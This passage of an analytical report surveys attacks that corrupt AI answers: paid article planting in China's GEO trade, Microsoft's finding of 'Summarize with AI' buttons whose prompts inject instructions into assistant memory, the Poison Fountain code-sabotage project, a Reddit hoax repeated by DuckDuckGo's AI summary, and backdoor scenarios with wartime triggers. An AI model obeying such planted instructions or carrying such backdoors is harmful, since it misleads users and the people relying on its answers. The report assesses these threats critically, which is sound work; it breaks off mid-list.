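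The trade continued after the exposure. Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the exposure had made GEO better known. Firms had changed their language from offering to influence a model's answers to offering to improve the "accuracy" with which models understand a brand.

The consultancy 易观分析 (Analysys), in *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (2026), estimated China's GEO market at 250 million yuan (about $35 million) in 2025 and forecast 3 billion yuan for 2026. The figures include both honest and dishonest work, and Analysys has a reason to be optimistic because it advises companies to use GEO. It also warns clients that trying to deceive AI will eventually backfire.

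The trade also exists outside China. 404 Media, an American technology news site, reported that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had secretly spammed a Reddit forum on biohacking so that chatbots would pick up their posts. In response, the moderators banned new posts on both subjects, so genuine users lost a place to discuss them, whether or not any chatbot repeated the spam.

### Answers for investors

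A misleading answer about a company's shares could cost someone much more than one about a coffee machine. Caixin Global, a Chinese business news service, describes meetings before earnings announcements at which listed companies, their public relations firms and GEO firms plan what investors will read in AI answers. The GEO firm first records how chatbots answer questions investors are likely to ask. It then writes articles that support the client's preferred account and places them on sites the chatbots draw on. Clients use the service to bury bad news about themselves or to spread damaging claims about competitors.

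The service costs roughly 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) a quarter, or 20,000 to 30,000 yuan for a single month. The firms guarantee that 80% to 90% of investors who ask AI about the company's earnings will see the tailored version, but they cannot observe the answers that individual investors receive. Investors who see the tailored version would lose money only if they believed it and traded on it, and the price then moved against them. Caixin Global identifies no investor who lost money this way.

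Official filings also give chatbots a reliable source for revenue and profit, whereas the articles planted in the wristband test had no such source to compete with. Planted articles are probably more effective on questions without a definite answer, such as whether a fall in profit is temporary. An answer to such a question can steer an investor even if every number in it is correct.

Caixin Global supports its warning by citing Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can corrupt a model. That finding has little bearing on this trade because it concerns training data that makes a model produce gibberish, whereas a GEO firm has to get persuasive articles into search results. The firm could need far fewer or far more than 250 articles, depending on how much else the search finds.

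One expert cited by Caixin Global advises investors to compare answers from several AI tools and to ask for sources. Asking for sources is the better advice, since chatbots may agree only because they all found the same planted articles.

### What courts and regulators have done

Legal experts disagree on how well Chinese law covers dishonest GEO. Professor Zhao Binghao, cited by Caixin Global, thinks the advertising and competition laws do not clearly address AI-generated content and leave liability and penalties unsettled. Chen and Zhu think existing law does cover invented rankings and reviews, but that newer methods are hard to classify and their effects hard to prove. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, an overview by lawyers, takes a similar view. Ge (2026), a law scholar at Fudan University, proposes judging each kind of GEO by whether it is truthful, transparent, legitimate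 and proportionate.

Chen and Zhu explain that a regulator pursuing false advertising does not have to prove that an AI system quoted the false claim or that a customer believed it. This makes enforcement easier, but it also means that a fine would not in itself be evidence that anyone was harmed.

A case that China's Supreme People's Court publicised in September 2026 supports the view that existing law is usable. A software company used AI to write tens of thousands of articles about competitors' inventory software (China National Radio, 2026). The titles imitated customers' questions, such as how good a product was or how to use it. People who searched for a competitor's product landed on the company's own website. A court in Wuxi found this to be unfair competition and ordered the company to pay one competitor 3,000 yuan, or a little over $400.

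The articles targeted search engines, and the court did not decide whether any chatbot had repeated them. But the method closely resembles dishonest GEO, and a chatbot that searches the web could have found the same pages. The sum is about 6% of the price Caixin Global reports for one quarter of GEO service, so it would hardly deter a firm with paying clients.

Regulators have acted too, mostly against AI-generated content in general. After the March broadcast, *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reported warnings from regulators and experts. *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (OECD, 2026) mentions efforts by the China Advertising Association and the social media platform Xiaohongshu to set and enforce standards. On 30 April, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, began a four-month campaign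 against AI disinformation and other misuse (CGTN, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026).

The regulator announced its first results on 6 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) names Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek, which develop AI models or run AI services. None of them is a GEO firm, so the announcement is not evidence that regulators had punished anyone for selling manipulated answers.

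### Instructions behind a button

In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) described a different commercial method, which it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source. If the assistant saved that instruction in its memory, it could favour that company in later conversations.

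The method uses prompt injection for a form of retrieval poisoning, since the hidden instruction plants a memory that the assistant later retrieves. It affects only that user's assistant, and the user can end the effect by deleting the memory if they think to look for it.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies were all legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites. Websites can easily add buttons with such links using free software, which its makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

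This is good evidence that ordinary companies are trying the method, but much weaker evidence that it works. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. Fifty is the number of different prompts, not of people who clicked on them, and it excludes buttons whose links never appeared in the emails Microsoft examined.

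The serious harms in Microsoft's report are invented examples, which it labels as scenarios. In one, a business owner asks whether to invest the company's reserves in cryptocurrency, follows the biased advice and goes bankrupt. Microsoft does not report a real customer who suffered such a loss.

### Sabotage as protest

Some opponents of AI want to damage models and say so openly. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026. It asks website owners to hide links to a practically endless supply of faulty code on their sites, so that crawlers gathering training data will collect it. An insider told the technology site The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

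The group agrees with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and says it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". It does not think regulation is enough, because the technology has already spread around the world. That spread also limits the group's own plan, since planted code can affect only models that developers have yet to train or update, not copies that people have already downloaded.

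Landymore doubts that many website owners will take part or that AI companies will have much trouble removing the code. The code looks like other code on the web, so it might get past general filters, as the false claims planted by Graf and colleagues did. But developers can run code automatically and discard programs that fail. The web also already contains plenty of programming mistakes, so the project would have to add a great deal of faulty code to make a noticeable difference.

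If the sabotage worked, it would probably harm users before AI companies. A programmer might put a model's faulty suggestion into a product used by people with no part in the dispute. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage" from such campaigns. No public evidence so far shows that Poison Fountain has harmed a model.

A Reddit group called r/poisonai had a more visible success. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the group has 46,000 followers and describes it as a community for discussing data poisoning and how AI companies collect web text. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, Dellinger (2026) says more bluntly that the group aims to produce misinformation that AI models will accept uncritically.

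Members posted that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies after biting President Donald Trump, and that Trump had then died of it on 7 June 2026. One post gave Vance's age as 205 and cited an article written in red crayon on a restaurant colouring sheet. By 25 June, the search engine DuckDuckGo was showing users an AI summary with the claim that Trump had died of rabies. Antipov reports that Brave's AI search feature also repeated the story of Vance's death.

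The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that DuckDuckGo's answer cited a page on a fake local news site and an unrelated ABC News report. The citation and the gap of under three weeks between the supposed death and the answer both suggest that the false claim came from a web page retrieved by the search feature. DuckDuckGo's AI tools use models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, and the group almost certainly misled the search feature without changing any of these models.

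DuckDuckGo said that the feature had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer. Brave replied that no search engine is an oracle of truth and that users should check sources themselves. That advice is reasonable for a president's death, which anyone can look up in a newspaper, but harder to follow on a subject that few reliable sources cover. Reddit took no action against the group because it considers the posts satire. A person reading the forum would probably see the joke, but the summary left out the crayon and presented the death as news.

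A media researcher at Monash University told AdNews that the group is doing much the same as companies that try to get their brands into AI answers. The comparison is fair for the method, but the protesters benefit when people notice the manipulation, while a dishonest GEO firm depends on nobody noticing. Protest is therefore likely to make up a larger share of known cases than of all cases.

### Attacks that people mistake for poisoning

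People also use the word "poisoning" for attacks that do not involve what a model learns or looks up. For example, a downloaded model file can contain malware that runs as soon as someone opens the file, though the model itself may be sound. A security scanner is much more likely to find malicious code in a file than a backdoor in a model's weights.

Sabotage by staff counts as poisoning when an employee slips false examples into the training data. Crashing the training run or altering the software that controls it is a different kind of damage, which checking the data would not reveal.

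Publishing lies with the help of AI is poisoning only if the lies change what a model does. A self-published article on the Chinese portal Sina (2026) about the poisoning trade includes a Shanghai police case about AI-written smears against a carmaker, but those smears could have hurt the carmaker through human readers alone.

### What the incident databases count

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI and classifies events as incidents if harm has occurred. AI writes the summaries and the reasons for each classification. Seven of the monitor's entries concern the kinds of manipulation covered in this section and the previous one, and they show why counting entries is a poor way to measure harm.

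Three of the seven are about GEO in China. One of them, *AI-Generated Content Embeds Undisclosed Ads and Exposes Personal Data in China* (2025), dates from November, before the television broadcast. The other two, from 2026, cover largely the same affair. A fourth, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, records the bixonimania experiment as an incident. A fifth is about DuckDuckGo.

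*AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* presents an official warning as an incident. The entry lists harm to health, property, markets and political security, but it names no victim and gives no date or place for any of it. Someone who searched the monitor for threats to public safety could easily mistake the entry for a record of an attack.

The remaining entry, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, gives the number of companies as "over 50". Microsoft found 50 prompts from 31 companies, so the entry seems to confuse the two figures. It also treats the harm as real because Microsoft observed attempts, although Microsoft did not show that any of them harmed a user.

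The monitor is also unreliable about causes. *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* describes GEO as poisoning training data, although the trade works mostly through retrieval. *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the false answer to "training or input data" without establishing which, though the fix depends on it.

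The AI Incident Database, a separate project, handled the DuckDuckGo case more carefully. Its entry has a named editor, groups three news reports under one incident and identifies the page that the answer cited. But it also uses a broad idea of harm, listing Trump, Vance, the general public and "epistemic integrity" (roughly, the reliability of what people know) among those harmed. The database also includes Tay, as Incident 6. Neither entry involves a physical injury.

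### No confirmed deaths or large losses

These records contain no confirmed death, injury or large financial loss caused by a model poisoned in training. The confirmed effects are false or biased answers, most of them through retrieval, and the only sum a court has awarded is the 3,000 yuan in Wuxi. A complete search of the incident databases might find a more serious case, though Semgrep knew of no public evidence of poisoning in widely used open models.

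This is weak evidence that no such harm has occurred. A well-made backdoor leaves a model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, so the model's owner may have no reason to investigate. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, points out that a few hundred poisoned files can easily escape notice in a huge and varied training set, and their effects can remain in a system indefinitely.

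Even when someone notices the harm, its cause is hard to establish, because an unpoisoned model can make the same mistake. Chen and Zhu explain that outsiders cannot see inside the models and that nobody can fully trace how a claim spread across several websites and ended up in an answer. They want GEO firms, websites and AI companies to keep records of what they published, used and removed. Without these records, an investigator may have only a screenshot of the answer.

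The databases also rely on published articles, so they don't include cases in which a company discovers a poisoned model and quietly replaces it. Even if the company tells a regulator, the report may remain confidential.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much the silence can tell us. Suppose that N harmful cases have occurred and that each has the same independent chance d of becoming publicly known as poisoning. Then

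P(no case on record) = (1 − d)^N

If d is 10%, there is about a 35% chance that ten real cases would all go unrecorded, but only about a 0.5% chance that fifty would. The 10% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. For a small loss to one customer, d could be far below 10%, in which case even thousands of cases might go unrecorded. A disaster that killed many people would attract investigators with the time and authority to examine the model, so its cause would be more likely to become known. The absence of recorded cases is therefore stronger evidence against past disasters than against many small losses.

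## Studies of how people act on wrong or slanted AI answers

Researchers test how often people follow false answers by giving volunteers wrong or slanted AI advice and comparing their decisions with those of people who received better advice or none. In most of these experiments, the researchers inserted errors themselves, told an ordinary model to argue for one side, or used mistakes an ordinary model had made, so no poisoned model was involved.

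The cause of an error matters little in a study of how people rely on AI answers, because readers cannot see why an answer is wrong. But in these studies, researchers choose how often errors appear, so the results cannot show how often a real poisoned model would mislead people.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the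 rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A backdoored model would build trust in much the same way, by giving good answers until the trigger appeared. It might also be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, so users would have fewer chances to become suspicious.

Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI took part in the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

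Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct AI advice, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases was about 28 points lower. Part of the gap comes from the help that correct advice gave the comparison group. The trial had no group working unaided, so it cannot show how much worse bad advice is than no advice.

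Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by recording each doctor's answer before and after the AI advice. The 46 doctors working in dermatology used a system that looked up and cited medical documents. With its advice, their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. In 48 of those decisions, the doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of the 48, or 64.6%.

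The doctors were much more likely to keep their own answer when they thought that none of the cited sources supported the wrong one (23 of 25 cases) than when at least one source seemed to support it (8 of 23). The numbers are small, and harder questions may explain part of the difference because the researchers did not assign the citations at random. The result is still worrying for retrieval poisoning, because a doctor who checked the citation would find that the planted page does state the wrong answer.

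Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium (2026)* reports that Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians systematically biased AI advice, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Warnings look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians used ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. Physicians who also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The ratings came from three other AI models, so they might fail if a planted page misled those models as well as ChatGPT.

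Doctors can also improve on poor advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested 228 American critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Those who saw a single AI-recommended treatment chose one of the best options 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation. The figure for physicians without AI was 47.1%, which was not significantly different from 56.3%.

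When the advice was poor, these physicians often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. A few said the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. This is good evidence that doctors don't simply obey a machine. But the errors in this study came from an imperfect system rather than an attacker, and a small adjustment would not make a tenfold overdose safe.

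The way a chatbot presents itself can also affect whether people trust its wrong advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots (2025)* tested several versions of a chatbot with community health workers in India. In clear-cut cases, the workers trusted 90% of the wrong advice from a chatbot that posed as a friend, but 9.1% from one that spoke for the health department. The official version apparently led them to slow down and check the advice.

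### Patients and the public

People without medical training are less able to check a medical answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 300 such people. Participants correctly identified whether a medical answer came from a doctor or an AI model only about half the time. When physicians had judged an AI answer inaccurate, participants still rated it about as highly as doctors' answers and said they were likely to follow it. However, participants in this online study risked nothing by saying so, and people might be more careful with their own health.

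Reports of what people did after talking to a chatbot are somewhat better evidence. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. The model was not set up to mislead them, so the figure does not show how many would have followed bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification.

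Other research suggests that many people fail to use a chatbot's advice even when it is good. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. Three models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than a control group that used web searches or their own knowledge.

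Participants often left out symptoms, and many did not include the chatbot's correct suggestions in their final answers. They dropped wrong suggestions only slightly more often than correct ones. Of the conditions the chatbots mentioned, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in participants' final answers.

The best evidence from real medical care comes from *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot was not poisoned, but its advice was clearly slanted. It almost always attached warnings when it mentioned antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, and it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The researchers attribute this slant to developers'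 fear of legal liability.

Access to the chatbot reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and increased the share who had tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of patients with access used it. Among those users, prescriptions fell by an estimated 27 points and tests rose by an estimated 16. Both changes match the direction of the chatbot's slant, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the slant from the effect of having a chatbot at all.

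The researchers found no sign that patients' health suffered in the short term, and some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary. The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' views, and were largely absent among those who insisted on their own authority. Listening to patients is usually good, but in this case it allowed the chatbot's slant to affect treatment.

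### Open and hidden political persuasion

Chatbots can be very persuasive when they argue openly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the issues and were paid to research them. On a 100-point scale, the AI models moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

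The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. An AI model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were almost no more likely to think a partner had made things up when more of its claims were false. A poisoned model could therefore persuade people with false claims. Most of the effect wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

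The participants in these conversations had agreed to discuss a political issue. A poisoned chatbot would more often give slanted answers in conversations about something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people who used a specially built chatbot for everyday tasks. After a month of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

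Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved support for a monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The effect of hidden persuasion could easily be zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, hidden persuasion had a small detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

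One reason is that people seldom saw the message. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the hidden-persuasion group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers tried to create more opportunities, such as by showing everyone an economics news story.

Low exposure cannot fully explain the smaller effect. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among people who received the message at least once, the effect was about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats offered more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages, but their views did not change more. The researchers suggest that a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained argument. Sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues'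 finding about the number of claims, but neither study proves that length was the cause.

Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey. It was larger among people who had chats in the previous 24 hours where the subject could have come up than among those who had such chats in the previous week. These groups used the chatbot differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The hidden persuasion was partly noticeable. Participants who received it rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Stronger persuasion might change more minds but would also be easier to notice.

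This experiment resembles poisoning more closely than an open debate does, but Velez and colleagues instructed the chatbot to bring up a subject, whereas a planted falsehood usually appears because a user has asked about that subject. Someone who asks whether a candidate took bribes will read the answer more closely than a passing remark in a chat about holiday costs. The researchers say that manipulating a chatbot's sources, as in generative engine optimisation, could have larger effects than they found.

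### Money and code

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. After a conversation with an AI model or a professional fundraiser, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. The sums were small and the cause was genuine, so the result is weak evidence of how many people would pay for a worthless health product. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, but a dishonest seller needs the effect to last only until the purchase.

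The most direct evidence on poisoning comes from the experiment with 30 professional developers mentioned earlier, because its tools were actually poisoned. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023) counted how many developers in each group wrote code with each flaw in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*. The generation tool in the table is the assistant resembling ChatGPT.

| Flaw | No tool | Poisoned completion tool | Poisoned generation tool |
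|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44% | 80% | 100% |
| Weak encryption mode | 11% | 30% | 80% |
| Database query open to attack | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| System command open to attack | 20% | 50% | 70% |

In the database task, nine of the ten developers with the poisoned generation tool wrote an insecure query, but so did nine of the ten without any tool. A high rate of insecure code therefore doesn't show on its own that the poisoning caused it. The poisoning seems to have made a difference to the other three flaws, although the groups were small.

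Security expertise gave partial protection. Four of the ten developers with the generation tool worked in cybersecurity, and they accepted the poisoned suggestion in 11 of 16 instances, compared with 22 of 24 for the other six. None of the developers knew that the tool was poisoned, and no colleague reviewed their code afterwards as one might at a software company.

Ordinary assistants can also make programmers overconfident. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that another user study reached partly conflicting conclusions.

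All these studies tested tools that suggest code to someone writing a program. According to *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases (2026)*, developers increasingly hand whole tasks to agents and review less of the result. Agents can also write much less secure code when the existing code is insecure. One accepted flaw could therefore lead agents to write others, without any further poisoning.

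### Small effects on many people

An effect too small to matter to one person could still matter if it reached millions. Take an invented election with 10 million voters, 30% of whom use a manipulated chatbot. Suppose that half of those users do not already support the side it favours, and that the chatbot wins over 1% of them, as in the experiment on basic income. Then

votes gained = 10,000,000 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 15,000

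If all these voters would otherwise have chosen the main rival, the margin changes by 30,000 votes, or 0.3% of the total. That could decide a very close election, and Velez and colleagues agree that effects of this size might matter in one.

The calculation assumes that every user gets eight weeks of hidden persuasion, that people who change their opinion about a policy also change their vote, and that nobody exposes the manipulation. Most of these assumptions favour the attacker. Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to move, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. Applying their confidence interval to the calculation gives a range from a loss of 24,000 votes to a gain of about 55,000. An outsider who plants false pages would have far less control over a chatbot than its owner does.

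Voters also get information from campaigns, news reports and friends. In Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots persuaded people more effectively than standard campaign advertisements did. But the hidden persuasion in the basic-income experiment had an effect similar to that of ordinary advertising, which rival campaigns already use against each other. For political opinions, the evidence so far favours the view that other influences weaken the effect.

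The argument about large numbers is stronger for health, because one patient's overdose does not cancel out another's. In their hospital study, Chen and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. If one in a million of them received a dangerous planted answer and a tenth of those people acted on it, 23 people would do so each week, or about 1,200 a year. Both fractions are invented, and the yearly figure assumes that the falsehood stays in place all year. An experiment with 10,000 patients would almost certainly not detect a danger this rare, so small average effects in such studies do not rule it out.

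Doctors and pharmacists would prevent harm to some of these 1,200 people, especially if they checked the dose in a reference book rather than with another chatbot.

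## Scenario studies of threats to public safety and social stability

Researchers cannot test a poisoned model on a city's power supply, so projections of harm on that scale come from scenarios. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) has the fullest set. The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli think tank, published this memorandum as part of a project that Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry support.

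Hershkovitz argues that poisoning is easier to begin than hacking or propaganda. A hacker has to break into a protected system and a propagandist needs people to read the message, but someone who poisons data can leave it where an organisation will collect it during ordinary work. Hershkovitz concludes that poisoning is already a practical weapon, citing Tay, the Pravda network and two sets of research demonstrations. None of these four cases involves a known injury, so the plausibility of the scenarios depends on the reasoning behind them.

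### Power, transport and public health

Grid operators must constantly balance supply and demand, and they increasingly use machine learning to forecast demand, schedule power stations and spot faults. In Hershkovitz's scenario, an attacker changes the historical records these models learn from, or feeds them false sensor readings. The models then underestimate demand before a heatwave, the operator has too little capacity ready, and the power fails. Overestimating demand can also cause a blackout, because too much generation disturbs the grid's frequency and voltage until safety equipment shuts down parts of the grid. Blackouts harm people when hospitals and emergency services lose electricity.

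Hershkovitz supports the first step with a 2023 study of data poisoning in smart grids and with research on regression, a statistical method common in forecasting. These studies concern specialised models, not large general ones. A forecasting model learns from a utility's own records, which an attacker can't change by posting on the web. The attacker would need an insider or a break-in, which removes much of the supposed advantage over hacking. Hershkovitz doesn't estimate how often a bad forecast would get past the operators and cause a blackout.

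In the road scenario, a central navigation model keeps learning from data sent back by a company's vehicles. A few compromised vehicles send false data, and the updated model then misreads signs or overlooks obstacles across the fleet. The driving experiments described earlier suggest that a poisoned model could make such mistakes, but they did not test whether a few vehicles could corrupt the rest.

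For aviation, Hershkovitz cites a 2024 study of models that detect abnormalities in the position signals that aircraft broadcast. These models are also specialised, and they only raise alarms. The danger of poisoning one therefore comes from a second attack, such as false position signals, that the poisoned model fails to detect.

Public health agencies increasingly watch social media for early signs of an outbreak. An attacker could flood it with invented symptoms to cause a false alarm, or try to hide a real outbreak. Attackers can get access more easily than at a power company, because anyone can post. Laboratory tests would probably expose a false alarm within days, but an outbreak the system missed would not prompt any tests. Hershkovitz cites a medical experiment, but it poisoned a regression model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, not a system for detecting outbreaks.

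### Intelligence and targeting

In the military scenario, an attacker poisons a public data set or a freely available model. A defence agency downloads the model and fine-tunes it for secret work, so the attacker never has to enter a classified network. The model later misses enemy vehicles in a satellite image or labels friendly ones as hostile, and a commander who trusts it fires on the wrong target. Hershkovitz thinks the risk is greatest for images from space, because they are often hard to check on the ground. A poisoned model could then distort assessments for months.

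This scenario does involve large general models, but it relies on poison surviving the agency's fine-tuning, and the experiments described earlier had mixed results on whether it does. Hershkovitz's best-known example, the altered stop sign, does not support the scenario, because the classifier it fooled was not poisoned. Whether a wrong label leads to a wrong strike depends on how many people and other sensors must confirm the target before anyone fires, and armies rarely publish this.

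Hershkovitz also describes slower damage, in which an army relying on poisoned forecasting models sends spare parts to the wrong bases or schedules maintenance too late, and gradually becomes less ready to fight. Each mistake would look like ordinary inefficiency, so the attack would be hard to detect, but the attacker could also hardly tell whether it was working.

### Finance and public services

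Banks use specialised models to score borrowers, detect fraud and estimate risk, and some funds let models trade. In Hershkovitz's scenario, an attacker alters the historical data behind these models so that they treat illegal transfers as normal or misprice a type of asset. Losses build up with nothing that looks like a break-in. A hostile state might use the same method to strain banks at a politically sensitive moment.

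A thief who mounts such an attack needs the fraud model to keep missing a few transfers, and would want to avoid a crisis because it would bring investigators. A hostile state that wants a crisis would have to corrupt models at many institutions, and those models learn partly from private records. Hershkovitz says that criminal groups already sell data poisoning as a service, but the source for this is a web article, not a documented sale or theft.

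The scenario for public services leads most directly to social instability. In it, several government departments build on the same language model to sort visa applications, emergency calls and benefit claims. The model is poisoned, so people who need an ambulance wait and people who qualify for support do not get it. Hershkovitz expects citizens to lose confidence in the government and to blame it rather than the software. This is plausible because people already blame governments for failed computer systems, but Hershkovitz cites no study of how the public would react.

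### Backdoors that wait for a crisis

In Hershkovitz's most alarming scenario, an attacker plants a backdoor in a model used in these sectors. The trigger is something that occurs only in wartime, such as a pattern painted on enemy vehicles or a kind of radio interference. The model passes its tests and works normally for years, then fails when an army or a government depends on it most. Defenders cannot deter an attack they do not know about, and they may mistake the failure for an ordinary error.

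The research behind this scenario does concern language models. One of the 2025 studies that Hershkovitz cites tested hidden behaviour that appears only after someone fine-tunes the model, and another placed backdoors in rarely active parts of a model. Both support the claim that a backdoor can stay hidden. But the attacker in the scenario must also guess, years ahead, what a particular sensor will record in a future war, and cannot test the attack on the real system.

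The backdoor also has to survive updates to the model. If each major update had a 30% chance of removing it (an invented figure), the chance that it still worked after four updates would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. An attacker might accept those odds for a cheap extra weapon, but would be unwise to make a war plan depend on it.

### China's warnings

China's Ministry of State Security, which handles intelligence and domestic security, has issued two prominent warnings about poisoned AI. The August 2025 warning is the source of the 11.2% figure discussed earlier. It also covered accidental pollution, including what the ministry called "recursive pollution", in which false text written by one AI model becomes training data for the next. Vientiane Times (2025) lists the harms by sector: abnormal movements in financial markets, wrong diagnoses in health care and, under public safety, misled public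 opinion and panic.

Zhang Xi, the cyberspace security professor, told Zou that three manipulated image frames had made self-driving vehicles mistake pedestrians for rubbish bags, with collisions in 92% of tests. As with Zhang's figure on misdiagnosis, the study is not identified, so readers cannot check which vehicles were tested or how. Zhang also counted material contrary to China's "core socialist values" as malicious poisoning, and gave the example of foreign models that produced separatist text about Tibet. A model could learn to write such text from ordinary foreign books and newspapers, without any attacker.

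Shen Yang, a professor at Tsinghua University, said that attempts to manipulate AI are usually isolated acts rather than coordinated conspiracies, but that together they can wear away public trust.

The ministry issued the second warning on 21 April 2026, according to Trivium China (2026). The text, carried by the Chinese news site Huanqiu, describes an organised trade in which some firms produce false content, others register accounts and others manipulate rankings. The ministry distinguished this trade from "model poisoning", in which someone plants a backdoor through fine-tuning, plug-ins or altered software interfaces. It called such backdoors a direct threat to AI in government, medicine and finance.

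The ministry then grouped the harms under three kinds of security:

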